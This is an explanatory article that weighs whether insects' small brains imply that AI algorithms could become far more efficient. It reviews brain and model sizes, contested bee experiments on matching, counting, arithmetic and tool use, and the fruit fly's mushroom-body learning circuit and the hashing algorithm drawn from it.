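# What insect brains suggest about how much more efficient AI algorithms could become

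## What is the argument from insect brains to better AI algorithms?

The argument from insect brains holds that AI algorithms could become much more efficient, because insects do so much with so few neurons. A honeybee has roughly one million neurons, while a human has about 86 billion. Yet the bee navigates, avoids collisions, collects nectar from many kinds of flower and tells its nestmates where the best patch is. People who make the argument infer that the bee's brain runs on very good algorithms, and that AI, which they believe uses far more computation on similar tasks, could run on algorithms as good. AI systems might then become much more capable on existing hardware, perhaps quite suddenly. James Marshall of Opteran, a company that sells insect-inspired software for robots, gave a version of this view to Fortune (2022), saying that AI would have advanced faster if researchers had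 paid more attention to animals with simple brains.

### How big are the brains and the models?

Neurons affect one another through connections called synapses. A synapse is the closest thing in a brain to a parameter, or weight, which is one adjustable number in an artificial neural network. Training a network means adjusting those numbers until the outputs are good, and animals learn partly by strengthening and weakening synapses. The match is loose, and much of the dispute is about how loose, but it allows a rough comparison of size between brains and networks.

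| | Neurons | Synapses or parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | about 6,400 or 20,600 synapses, depending on the dataset |
| Fruit fly, female, brain only | 139,255 | about 50 million synapses |
| Fruit fly, male, brain and nerve cord | over 166,000 | 125 million synapses |
| Honeybee | about 1 million | about 1 billion synapses |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1,000 trillion synapses |
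| Kimi K3.1 Pro (AI model, 2026) | no direct counterpart | 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion active at once |

Only the worm and fly figures come from nearly full counts, and even those depend on method. *C. elegans* has 6,393 chemical synapses according to *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, but 20,589 in the reconstruction used in *Synaptic polarity and sign-balance prediction using gene expression data*. The fly rows come from connectomes, which are maps of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* describes the female map, and *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the male one, which includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Its roughly 27,000 additional neurons can hardly account for its 75 million additional synapses, so the two teams probably also detected synapses differently.

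The bee figures are estimates. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives a million neurons and a billion synapses, as does *Insect-Inspired Navigation Algorithm for an Aerial Agent Using Satellite Imagery*. The BioNumbers database entry *Number of neurons in brain* gives 960,000 neurons, and *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives about 810,000 for a worker bee, with 430,000 of them in the optic lobes, which process input from the eyes. The human neuron count is also uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify the famous 86 billion, and that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion. The number of human synapses is even less certain. AI Impacts gives 1,000 trillion for the whole brain, while *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* gives 150 trillion for the cortex, which holds about a fifth of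 the brain's neurons.

These uncertainties are small compared with most of the gaps between the rows, which are several factors of ten. The human brain has about 86,000 times as many neurons as the bee's and, by AI Impacts' figures, a million times as many synapses.

The table includes Kimi K3.1 Pro because its maker, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, released the weights, so its size is public. The figures come from TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model has two sizes because it is a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network runs on any given input. Counting all its parameters, it has 2,800 times as many connections as a bee brain and about 1/360 as many as a human brain. Counting only the active parameters, it has about a hundred times as many as the bee brain.

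Two networks of the same size can differ in ability because of their training, though. Moonshot AI's K3.1 Pro is its earlier model Kimi K3 after much more post-training, a later stage of training that builds particular skills. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the same number that the company's *Kimi K3* lists for the older model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3 scored 55.95% and K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on the company's own test of long coding tasks. Something similar may be true of brains, where evolution did much of the preparation.

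### What does "efficient" mean here?

Neuron and parameter counts still have to be converted into computation, which is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The conversion is fairly easy for an artificial network. Each active parameter typically takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token (a word or piece of a word), so K3.1 Pro uses very roughly 200 billion FLOP per token. For a bee, the conversion requires guessing how often each synapse carries a signal and how many FLOP each signal is equivalent to.

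Algorithmic efficiency is performance per unit of computation, holding the hardware fixed. If a new training method reaches the same test score with a tenth of the FLOP, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms and data that use them. A company that doubles its chips and finds the tenfold better method has raised its effective compute twentyfold. Algorithmic headroom is how much further algorithmic efficiency could rise before it meets a practical or physical limit. With three orders of magnitude of headroom, today's chips could eventually do work that would now take a thousand times as many chips. The argument from insect brains is an attempt to estimate this headroom from biology.

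"Efficient" can mean several things, however, and the argument often merges three of them.

One kind of computation is inference compute, the operations a finished system performs each time it recognizes a flower or answers a question. Claims about tiny brains are mostly about inference compute, because a neuron count describes an animal's brain but not what it took to produce that brain.

Computation to learn, or training compute, is the computation used to produce the system. A network can take a lot of computation to train but little to run. For an insect, it is unclear what to count as training. A bee learns only during its short life, but natural selection shaped the plan for its brain over a very long time, and including that history makes an enormous difference to the estimate.

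The remaining one is sample efficiency, meaning how few examples or trials a learner needs to reach a given performance. Bees seem to do well on this measure. AI Impacts describes an experiment in which Howard and colleagues trained bees to pick an image with one shape more, or one fewer, than the image they had just seen. After 100 trials the bees chose correctly about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the number of examples depends on what one counts. *Insect-Inspired Navigation Algorithm* estimates that a bee whose eyes took in 60 frames a second, around the clock for a 60-day life, would see about 311 million scenes. That is an upper bound, since it ignores sleep and darkness, but it is more than six orders of magnitude larger than the 100 rewarded trials. Both are in some sense the data that the bee learned from.

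Confusing the three leads to bad inferences. Even if bees learn from very few trials, it doesn't follow that a chatbot could answer questions with less computation, because a learner might get more from each trial by doing more computation on it. Energy use is also easily confused with algorithmic efficiency. Opteran's chief executive, David Rajan, told Digital Trends that navigation tools modeled on the honeybee brain could be ultra-low-powered and also "orders of magnitude more efficient" than deep learning, the training of many-layered networks that underlies most current AI. But low power may come as much from a machine's hardware as from its algorithm, and algorithmic efficiency doesn't include gains from hardware.

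### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Insects do impressive things.
2. Their brains perform little computation.
3. Current AI needs more computation to do the same things.
4. The difference lies in the algorithms, and AI developers could discover better ones.
5. What is true of insect abilities is also true of general intelligence.
6. Large headroom makes sudden gains in AI capability likely.

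A lot of laboratory work supports the claim about insect abilities. Giurfa's (2025) review of honeybee research, *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains*, describes a rich range of behavior in which learning and memory are central. *Arthropod spatial cognition* notes that even the smallest known wasps and beetles, whose brains have about 10,000 cells or fewer, fly, mate and search for hosts. How impressive these abilities are is partly a matter of taste, and 65% accuracy on a two-way choice is far from reliable arithmetic.

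The claim that insect brains do little computation usually rests on neuron counts alone. The University of Sheffield press release *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI*, about a model of bee vision, quotes a researcher who calls the number of neurons needed for hard visual tasks "staggeringly small", even for recognizing human faces. But a brain with few neurons does little computation only if each neuron does little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bee performs some task with a billion synapses and an artificial network needs ten billion weights. For the same behavior and anatomy, the bee is ten times more efficient if a synapse does the work of one weight, and ten times less efficient if it does the work of a hundred.

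Showing that AI needs more computation than an animal also requires comparing them on a task that both perform. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a poor comparison for a bee because its size supports abilities that bees don't have, such as writing software. The right comparison is with a small network built for the bee's task, and it may show a smaller advantage for the bee. Loose comparisons are common. Rajan also told Digital Trends that bees find the shortest route between flowers in a fraction of the time that top supercomputers would need, but for a handful of flowers, a laptop finds that route long before a bee could fly it.

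The argument depends on inferring efficient algorithms from small numbers of neurons. Lab Manager's *Bees Can Count with Small Number of Nerve Cells in Their Brains* says that with so few nerve cells, bees "must implement very efficient computational algorithms". That doesn't necessarily follow, because an animal could also succeed with few neurons if each neuron is powerful, if it inherited most of the solution, or if the task is easier than it looks. The research in the article is partly about the last possibility. Bees scan a scene as they fly, which simplifies what reaches the brain so much that counting takes little brainpower. This can fairly be called a clever algorithm, but it depends on having a body that moves, so a program that receives a fixed image cannot simply copy it. The argument also depends on people or AI systems being able to find the better algorithm. Bees show that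 some solution exists in a million neurons, but they give little idea of how long it would take to find.

Opteran's claims concern drones, vehicles and robots. Extending the argument from insects to general intelligence, meaning the broad ability to reason, plan and learn new kinds of work, is much more ambitious. Learning may rest on a few general principles that brains of all sizes share, so that a thousandfold advantage in a bee hints at a thousandfold advantage elsewhere. But evolution may have tuned insect circuits tightly to a few problems, in which case their efficiency comes from specialization. If the extension to general intelligence fails, insects could still teach engineers a great deal about flying a drone through a forest, but forecasts for systems like Kimi would not change.

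The last premise uses the amount of headroom to forecast takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The reasoning is that a company needs years to build a hundred times as much computing capacity, whereas an algorithm is an idea and some code. A hundredfold better algorithm would therefore raise the effective compute of every chip the company owns about as soon as its engineers could retrain their models. But the amount of headroom doesn't determine how quickly the gains would come. Twenty improvements of about 26% each also multiply to a hundredfold, and if they came over ten years, progress would be gradual.

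### Three ways to read the evidence

People who agree on what bees do, and on how many neurons they have, can still draw quite different conclusions.

On the most dramatic reading, AI algorithms could become much more efficient. Insects, on this reading, get far more out of each operation than AI does, and the size of their advantage roughly indicates how much AI could still gain. Better algorithms would then have already evolved, and developers have yet to find them.

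Another reading is that brains perform about as well as artificial networks that use the same amount of computation. A bee's abilities then seem surprising mainly because people underestimate what a billion synapses can do. This reading supports the use of biological anchors, which are estimates of a brain's computation that forecasters use to predict how much computation AI will need. It gives no particular reason to expect much more efficient algorithms, but it doesn't rule them out, since brains might also fall well short of the best possible algorithm.

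The skeptical reading is that no valid comparison exists. Neurons are living cells with branches, chemistry and timing, an artificial unit is a line of arithmetic, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. Any ratio of bee to machine would then mostly reflect the conversion its author chose. Insects would be no evidence either way about how much more efficient algorithms could become, and forecasters would have to estimate that in some other way, such as from how fast algorithms have improved so far.

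## What can insects do with a million neurons or fewer?

Insects can learn to choose whichever of two things matches a third, pick the card with more shapes, roll a ball to where they need it, and copy a trick from a trained nestmate. Researchers mostly agree that insects did these things but disagree about how. A bee that flies to the card with more shapes may have compared two numbers or just gone to the busier picture. The difference matters for the argument about algorithms because, if going to the busier picture is enough, the task was easy and a small brain's success is not very surprising.

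Most of the honeybee experiments use a similar method. A researcher lures a foraging bee with sugar water, marks her with a dot of paint and lets her fly back and forth between the hive and the apparatus. The apparatus is often a Y-maze, a small enclosure where the bee chooses between two arms with a picture in each. She finds a drop of sugar water at the right picture and either nothing or bitter quinine at the wrong one. After training, the researcher puts up new pictures and removes the rewards, so the bee has to apply what she has learned to beat the 50% she would score by guessing.

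### Same and different

In 2001 Martin Giurfa and four colleagues reported that honeybees could learn to choose the option that matched a sample. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) describes the design. A bee saw a sample at the entrance of a maze, say a blue disk, and then had to choose between a blue and a yellow disk in the arms. The sample changed between visits, so always choosing the same color would not work for long. One group trained for 60 trials on two colors, and another on two black-and-white gratings, one vertical and one horizontal. When tested with gratings, bees trained only on colors chose the one that matched the sample, and bees trained only on gratings did the same with colors. Bees also transferred the rule between odors and colors. Other bees learned to choose the option that differed from the sample.

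The transfer to new materials goes beyond ordinary associative learning, in which an animal links a stimulus with the reward or punishment that follows it. Such learning would give a bee no reason to prefer one grating if it had never been rewarded on either. Critics suggested that the bees were showing flower constancy, a forager's habit of staying with one kind of flower as long as it provides a reward. Giurfa replies that flower constancy depends on a reward, and that the sample at the entrance never carried one. Flower constancy also can't explain the bees that learned to pick the option that differed from the sample.

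That reply seems to rule out flower constancy, but other simple explanations remain. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, a 2020 review, says that nobody had shown this kind of transfer across the senses even in nonhuman primates, but it leaves open whether the bees need a concept of matching or whether associative processes would be enough. A bee might, for instance, learn to approach or avoid whatever resembles the thing she just met. She would then be responding to a real but simple relation between two objects, and *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* describes a small network inspired by the insect brain that learns "same" and "different". The bees' memory for the sample is also short, lasting about five seconds when experimenters lengthened the path between the sample and the choice.

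Most of this evidence comes from honeybees. Giurfa rejects an earlier bumblebee experiment because the whole colony could enter the arena at once, so no one could tell which bee had learned what. *Relational similarity in wild bumblebees*, from November 2025, provides better evidence from bumblebees. Wild bumblebees solved matching problems that depended on relations between objects, and still solved them after the experimenters changed the spatial layout, a change that had given great apes trouble in earlier work. The experimenters couldn't control what the wild bees had already learned outdoors. Honeybee foragers also come to the maze with unknown prior experience, but their choices in the first trials are random, so they don't seem to know the answer already.

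### More, fewer and none

Research on counting in bees goes back to the mid-1990s, when Chittka and Geiger found that some honeybees searched for a feeder after passing the number of landmarks that had marked it before. *Counting insects*, a 2018 review, reports that several teams have since replicated the result. One team tracked bees in the field with radar and found that most relied on the distance they had flown, while a clear minority relied on the landmarks. In a more controlled laboratory version, bees could count up to about four landmarks, and they could follow a rule like "search after three" even when the landmarks changed in appearance. Giurfa describes a similar limit in a matching task. Bees trained to match cards by whether they showed two or three items could handle new colors, shapes and arrangements, but sometimes failed when the sample had four.

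In *Numerical ordering of zero in honey bees* (2018), Scarlett Howard and colleagues trained one group of bees to choose the card with more shapes and another to choose the card with fewer, using cards with one to six shapes. The news site Inverse reports that each group had ten bees, and that after training they were right about 75% of the time for "greater than" and 68% for "less than". When the experimenters then showed a blank card, the bees ranked it below the cards with shapes. The team compared this grasp of zero with that of African grey parrots and preschool children.

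Cards with more shapes usually also have more total outline (edge length), a larger area enclosing all the shapes (convex hull), and more frequent changes between light and dark (spatial frequency). Howard's cards all had the same amount of black, but edge length and spatial frequency were strongly correlated with the number of shapes (0.93 and 0.92). In *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021) used the same cards to investigate which property the bees were using. Their coauthor James Marshall is at Opteran, so doubts about whether the bees used number don't come only from people with a low opinion of bees' abilities.

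Researchers trained 20 honeybees, half to choose the card with more shapes and half the card with fewer, until each bee made eight correct choices out of ten in a row. This took 41 choices on average. On cards with an unfamiliar shape, the bees were right 71% of the time, much as in the original study. The researchers then tested them on pairs of cards that all had two shapes but differed in edge length, convex hull and spatial frequency. A bee that counts should have no preference between such cards, but about 68% of choices were consistent with using those other cues. In the last test, one card had three shapes with short edges and the other had two shapes with more total edge length. About 63% of choices were based on edge length rather than number.

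These results deserve considerable weight because three groups in Finland and China ran the study separately, and the people who scored the videos did not know which rule each bee had learned. The findings also suggest a simple explanation for the zero result. A blank card has no edges, no enclosed area and no changes between light and dark, so a bee could rank it lowest on each of these scales without any concept of zero. A model with nine simulated neurons that responded only to spatial frequency reproduced the choices that Howard's team had taken as evidence that bees use number, including the ranking of the blank card.

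The study shows that bees learn simpler cues when those cues and number lead to the same answer in training, but it doesn't show that bees can't count. People do something similar. MaBouDi and colleagues cite an experiment on adults by Leibovich and Henik, in which irrelevant visual cues explained half of the variation in how people compared sets of dots, even though the cues were a poor guide to number. In another study, some of the same researchers as in the bee study showed bumblebees ten cards at once, chosen to reveal any preference for edge length, area or other such cues. The bees did not seem to use those cues, but the researchers say a bee could still have solved the task by how long she took to look over all the shapes.

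Bees have taken shortcuts in other experiments too. When MaBouDi and others trained bumblebees to choose shapes by relative size, the bees seemed to have learned the rule, but their successive choices showed that partway through training they had switched to staying with whatever had just been rewarded and changing otherwise. High-speed video by Guiraud and colleagues (2018) showed that honeybees turned a test of spatial concepts into a simple discrimination by the way they flew past the patterns. Scanning flights may make counting easy in a similar way. In *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy*, Vasas and Chittka (2018) gave four simulated neurons the visual input that a bee gets as she scans a display, and the network could reliably estimate the number of items. If so few simulated neurons can do such a task, a bee's success at it with a million is very weak evidence of how efficient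 her brain is.

*An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line* (2022) tries to answer the objection. The experimenters trained bees on one number, then showed them a different number in identical displays on the left and right. Bees preferred the left when the new number was smaller than the one they knew and the right when it was larger. Because the two displays were the same, differences in edges or spatial frequency could not have guided the choice between them, and the experimenters say this answers the criticism. It does so only in part, because a bee could still have judged the display busier or emptier than the one she remembered and gone right or left accordingly.

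### Adding and subtracting one

The most famous claim about bees and number is that they can do arithmetic. It comes from the experiment mentioned earlier, in which Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues (2019, *Numerical cognition in honeybees enables addition and subtraction*) gave each of 14 honeybees 100 trials to learn to add or subtract one. At the entrance, a bee saw a sample card. If its shapes were blue, the correct card had one more shape, and if they were yellow, one fewer. The wrong card could show any other number from one to five, including the number on the sample. The sample had one, two, four or five shapes in training, but always three in the tests, and the test shapes were of an unfamiliar kind. Each bee made ten choices in each of four tests, or 140 choices per test.

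The objection about simple cues is weaker for the arithmetic task than for the zero task. Choosing the busier card often fails when the shapes are yellow, and it fails when they are blue whenever the wrong card is busier still. Edge length and convex hull also didn't rise or fall consistently with number on these cards. *Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn* (Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up on the method, explains why none of the obvious shortcuts, such as choosing the card most like the sample, or the larger card after blue, would have been reliable.

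But they considered the shortcuts one at a time, and a bee could mix them. She might sometimes pick the card closest in number to the sample, avoiding an exact match, and at other times pick the larger card after blue and the smaller one after yellow. Neither rule is addition or subtraction. The table gives the bees' actual scores in the four tests and the scores each rule would produce on its own.

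| Color of the three sample shapes | Right card | Wrong card | Bees' score | "Closest, but not the same" | "Larger after blue, smaller after yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (add one) | 4 | 5 | 72.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Blue (add one) | 4 | 2 | 66.4% | 50% | 100% |
| Yellow (subtract one) | 2 | 1 | 63.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Yellow (subtract one) | 2 | 4 | 67.9% | 50% | 100% |

A bee that used the "closest" rule for two-thirds of her choices and the color rule for the rest would score 67% on each of these tests. The real bees averaged 67.5%. In training, the same mixture of rules would be right about 81% of the time if the experimenters drew samples and wrong cards evenly. According to the follow-up paper, the real bees improved from 50% to about 80%.

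This doesn't prove that the bees mixed two rules, because bees that add and subtract but often make mistakes could produce the same averages. The errors should differ between the two cases, though. A bee with an imprecise sense of number should often choose wrongly when the wrong card shows the same number as the sample, because that number is only one away from the right answer, whereas a bee that mixes the rules should never make that mistake. The raw choices are public, so somebody could check which pattern they fit.

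*Quantitative abilities of invertebrates*, a 2021 review of methods, summarizes an exchange over similar doubts. Shaki and Fischer argued that Howard's tests were not demanding enough and should have included different problems with the same answer, such as 4 − 1 and 2 + 1. Howard and colleagues replied that they had used many different patterns and had controlled for convex hull, density, spatial arrangement and surface area. That list does not include spatial frequency, the cue that the nine-neuron model used.

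In their follow-up paper, Howard's team don't claim that bees can do arithmetic more complex than adding or subtracting one. They had expected each bee to grasp the rule suddenly, but found no consistent sign of a jump from guessing to steady success. Individual bees improved in very different ways.

### Balls, boxes and nestmates

In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues reported that bumblebees could learn to move a small ball to a target for sugar, and that they learned it well by watching another bee. Some improved on the method by moving a nearer ball, although the demonstrator had always moved a distant one. But some bees in such experiments rolled balls without any demonstrator, as Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*.

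A June 2026 study in *Science* by Akshaye Bhambore, Loukola and others used no demonstrator. *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems* (Kovac, 2026) describes a low chamber with pits in the floor and a sugar-filled artificial flower on the ceiling. The bees couldn't hover under the flower or reach it from the floor, so they had to roll a Styrofoam ball into the correct pit and climb on top. They already knew that the flower held sugar and that the ball could move, but nobody had shown them how to combine the two. Of 22 bees, 16 succeeded. A few others ignored the ball and tried to drink while hanging from the ceiling, which the experimenters did not count as a success.

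The 16 successes are harder to interpret than a score in a Y-maze because the task has no obvious chance level. Bumblebees roll balls without any reward, apparently for fun, and a ball pushed around for long enough will sometimes drop into the right pit. A bee that headed straight for the right pit on an early attempt would be strong evidence against chance. Still, a bee that ends up standing on the ball and drinking has combined two things she knew separately, in a setting unlike anything in her natural foraging.

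A new trick can spread through a bumblebee colony. In *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023) built a box that a bee could open in either of two ways. When they put a bee trained to use one of them into a colony, the others learned that way and mostly kept to it, even after discovering the alternative. Some bees opened the box without a demonstrator, but they were much less proficient.

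The 2024 experiment used a box that no bee seemed able to learn to open on its own. A red tab rotated the lid to uncover sugar water, but a blue tab blocked its path, so a bee had to push the blue tab first, for no reward. Three colonies had access to the closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and the third for 24, and no bee opened one. Training bees as demonstrators took about two days each. They wouldn't touch the blue tab until the experimenters put a reward under it and then gradually withdrew it.

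The experimenters then paired 15 untrained bees with these demonstrators, one at a time, for 30 to 40 sessions of up to 20 minutes. Five of the 15 learned to open the box, although none had been rewarded for the blue tab. Bridges and colleagues say this is the first evidence that a nonhuman animal can learn from another something too complex for it to work out alone. They can't rule out that one bee in a million would open the box by herself.

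The study's own analysis suggests that the bees did this without understanding the mechanism. Some demonstrators pushed the two tabs in separate steps, while others squeezed past both in a single movement. All five learners had watched a squeezer, and none of the five bees with a two-step demonstrator learned. If technique made no difference, all five successes would fall among the ten bees with squeezers about 8% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. Squeezing brings the unrewarded push much closer to the sugar, and an observer that follows directly behind a squeezing bee ends up squeezing too. On this reading, she can then learn the sequence by ordinary association, even though she would never have produced it herself.

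### Ranking colors and planning routes

Transitive inference means working out from "A beats B" and "B beats C" that A beats C. In 2019 Tibbetts and colleagues reported it in two species of paper wasp. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength*, published in January 2025, describes their design. A wasp stood in a box with a different color at each end, and one of the colors came with an electric shock. The wasps trained on four pairs made from five colors, A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with E, and the first color in each pair was safe. Then they chose between colors they had never seen together.

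A wasp can choose A over E without inference, because A never came with a shock and E always did. The informative test is B against D. Each had been the safe color in one pair and the dangerous color in another, so the wasps' direct experience favored neither. The wasps preferred B, as they would if they had ranked the colors. One simpler explanation is that a color takes on some of the value of the color it is paired with. B had appeared beside A, which was always safe, while both of D's partners had come with shocks at some point.

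After similar training with odors, honeybees relied on associative strength, meaning how strongly each odor on its own had come to predict the outcome, and did not behave as if they had a ranking. Wasps of this kind live in groups with strict hierarchies, where misjudging a rival can be harmful, and the 2025 paper mentions this as a possible reason for the wasps' success. If that is right, their skill is an adaptation to one kind of problem that also works with colors in an experiment, and it is little evidence of general reasoning in insects.

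Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* seem to plan with a very small brain, so they belong in the comparison even though they are not insects. *Portia* hunts other spiders and often approaches by a detour. In the 1990s Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson let spiders look at prey from a raised platform, then climb down and choose between routes, only one of which led to the prey. The spiders tended to choose the right route, even when it first took them away from the prey and out of sight of it. This looks like planning, since the spider acts on something it can no longer see, but it might not require a mental map. If a spider traced each route backward from the prey with its eyes and abandoned any route that broke off, it would end its search looking at the right place to start.

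### How far these abilities go

Even where the finding is secure, the scores are modest, with most between about 60% and 80% on a two-way choice. An insect could score 67% by knowing the answer a third of the time and guessing otherwise. Low motivation may explain some of the shortfall, since bees trade accuracy for speed and have little reason to be careful in tests without rewards.

Bees usually need 40 to 100 rewarded choices to reach these scores on a single rule, or many hours beside a demonstrator for the two-step box. The samples are also small, with 14 bees for arithmetic, 20 in the study by MaBouDi's team and 15 observers for the box. They are large enough to show that a group does better than chance, but too small to estimate how many bees in a hive could do the same.

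Insects can transfer the rule they learn in the matching task from one sense to another, but transfer in the other tasks is narrow. Nobody has shown that a bee trained to add one can add two, and the numbers in these experiments rarely go above six. No insect has learned a rule in one experiment and used it as a step in solving a quite different problem, the ability people mean when they call human intelligence general.

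A returning honeybee forager dances to tell her nestmates the distance and direction of food, and Bridges and colleagues note that young bees learn at least part of this skill from others. The dance conveys locations, though, and bees have no known way to describe a puzzle box to one another. Bumblebees don't accumulate discoveries over generations either, because in temperate regions a colony normally dies out within a year, and the young queens that survive have had little chance to learn from experienced foragers.

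### Which abilities are well established?

The best-supported finding is that insects learn associations well and use them flexibly. *Bees exhibit behavioural flexibility to learned visual cues* (Jeschke, Stahlsmeier and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which bumblebees flew through a tunnel with a transparent barrier and a light panel that changed color right after a bee's first collision. The bees learned to treat the color shown before the collision as a warning. When the barrier was gone and the panel showed that color, 81% of choices avoided the side that had been blocked.

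Matching by "same" and "different" is also well established as behavior in honeybees, because later studies confirmed it and the bees' transfer of it to new materials is hard to explain in other ways. It is still unclear what the bees represent when they do it. Evidence from several independent teams supports bees' use of landmark number, up to about four, and the spread of simple tricks by social learning, at least among bumblebees in the laboratory.

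The claim about zero is the weakest of the number claims, because the original cards allowed a simpler solution, and bees given a choice between the two preferred the simpler one. The evidence for arithmetic is stronger, but the published tests can't distinguish adding one from using a mixture of cruder rules. The evidence for the two-step box comes from only five successful bees, and the evidence for the ball and the pits comes from a single study that is six months old. The wasps' ranking behavior is clear enough, but it could be explained by value that transfers between neighboring colors.

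## How do such small circuits do it, and can machines copy them?

Two parts of the insect brain do much of the learning and navigating described so far, and researchers understand both well enough to write simplified versions as short programs. The mushroom body stores learned associations, such as the link between a smell and sugar. The central complex keeps track of which way the animal is facing and where home is. These programs help test whether insects use better algorithms, because researchers can count the operations in a program but can't yet do so for a bee's brain.

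### How a fly learns a smell

The mushroom body is easiest to follow in the fruit fly. *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem* (Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha, 2017) describes how the fly turns a smell into a code it can link to a memory.

A fly has about 50 types of smell receptor, and all the receptor cells of one type send their signals to the same place. A smell therefore reaches the brain as a list of about 50 numbers. The circuit rescales this list so that faint and strong whiffs of the same thing produce nearly the same numbers.

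The 50 channels then connect to about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells, each of which adds up the signals from about six channels. The selection of channels is largely random, and *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection* notes that the wiring differs from fly to fly. The Kenyon cells excite a single inhibitory neuron, which suppresses them all, so that only the 5% with the strongest input keep firing. Those 100 or so cells are the fly's code for the smell.

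Learning happens at the next connection, where the Kenyon cells pass their signals to only 34 output neurons on each side of the brain. These neurons push the fly toward a smell or away from it. *The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body* maps 15 compartments where Kenyon cells connect to output neurons, and each type of dopamine neuron supplies one or two of them. Some dopamine neurons fire when the fly gets an electric shock. If a Kenyon cell is active at about the same time, its synapses onto output neurons weaken in the compartments those dopamine neurons supply, as *Pairing-Dependent Plasticity in a Dissected Fly Brain Is Input-Specific* explains. A shock mainly weakens the push toward the smell, so the fly starts to avoid that smell. One pairing of smell and shock can be enough, according to *Visualization of learning-induced synaptic plasticity in output neurons*.

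The fly can learn so fast because the synapses of the 1,900 silent Kenyon cells don't change. Suppose, with invented strengths, that every Kenyon cell connects to an "approach" neuron with strength 1. Smell A activates 100 cells, so the approach neuron receives 100. The fly then gets a shock, and those 100 synapses drop to 0.2, so the next time the fly meets A, the neuron receives only 20. An unrelated smell B also activates 100 of the 2,000 cells, and by chance A activates about five of the same cells. B now produces 95 + 5 × 0.2 = 96, almost as much as before. A smell similar to A, with 60 cells in common, produces 40 + 60 × 0.2 = 52. After one shock, the fly strongly avoids A, is wary of similar smells, and responds to unrelated smells almost as before.

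Suppose the fly had no Kenyon cells and learned directly on the 50 channels. Most of these channels respond to most smells (Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha, 2017, *Supplementary Materials for A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem*). Say that 40 respond to A, 40 respond to B, and 32 respond to both. Before learning, each smell produces an output of 40. After the same shock, A's output falls to 8, but B's also falls, to 8 + 32 × 0.2 = 14.4, so the fly has learned to avoid nearly every smell. It could fix this by making much smaller changes and alternating between A and B until the weights settled on the few channels that tell them apart. Artificial networks learn in roughly this way, which is one reason they need so many examples.

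Learning quickly limits how many smells the fly can remember. Each punished smell weakens 5% of the synapses in a compartment, so after 14 unrelated smells about half of them are weak (1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%). By then a new smell would produce a response of about 59 rather than 100. Forgetting frees some capacity, but storing many more memories this way takes more cells or a sparser code.

A very cheap computer could run this simplified circuit. Forming the code takes about 12,000 additions (2,000 cells times six channels) plus some work to find the 100 strongest cells, and storing a memory takes about 100 small changes for each output neuron. The real circuit is more complicated. Some evidence suggests that learning also changes its earlier stage, and the same Kenyon cells seem to do other jobs. *A neural theory for counting memories* describes the mushroom body as a device that tracks how often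 a smell has occurred, counting only one, two, three or many.

### A search algorithm drawn from the fly

Dasgupta and colleagues noticed that the fly's code resembles locality-sensitive hashing, a tool that computer scientists already had. A search engine looking for the pictures most similar to a given one can't compare it in full with billions of others. It can instead give every picture a short code, called a hash, and compare the codes. Locality-sensitive hashing tends to give similar items similar codes. In the classical version, the computer multiplies each input number by a random number and adds up the products. It repeats this a few times with different random numbers, and the totals make up the code.

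The fly's version does no multiplying. Each simulated Kenyon cell adds up a random tenth of the inputs, there are many more cells than inputs, and the code consists of the few cells with the highest totals. To test this, Dasgupta and colleagues took 10,000 items from each of several standard datasets and measured how well the codes recovered each item's true nearest neighbors. On images of handwritten digits, with four totals or four winning cells per code, the fly method scored 44.8% and the classical method 16.0%. (The score is mean average precision, which rewards a method for ranking true neighbors near the top.)

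Only part of that nearly threefold gain comes from a better algorithm. A digit image has 784 pixels, so each classical total takes 1,568 operations and each fly cell about 78 additions. The 44.8% came from a network of 7,840 fly cells, which does about 615,000 additions per image, 98 times as much arithmetic as the classical method's 6,300 or so operations. A fairer comparison, on another set of images, used twenty fly cells for each classical total, so that both methods did the same amount of arithmetic. Picking the four strongest cells then scored 32.4%, and picking four at random, which is about as good as the classical method, scored 17.7%.

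Senge (2026) rebuilt the experiment in *A Connectome Test of the Fly Hashing Algorithm* and found a similar 3.1-fold advantage on the digits. But when Senge gave the classical method as much arithmetic as the large fly network, the classical method did better on every dataset. The fly method was competitive in some comparisons with a cruder classical code that keeps only one bit of each total. Networks that used the connections of actual flies did no better than networks with shuffled connections.

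So the method's large advantage is per active cell, not per operation. That may be the saving that matters in a fly, because a neuron uses more energy when it fires. An ordinary chip must do the arithmetic for every cell, including the 95% it then discards. Senge suggests that the method might suit chips that use most of their energy on active units, but did not test it on any.

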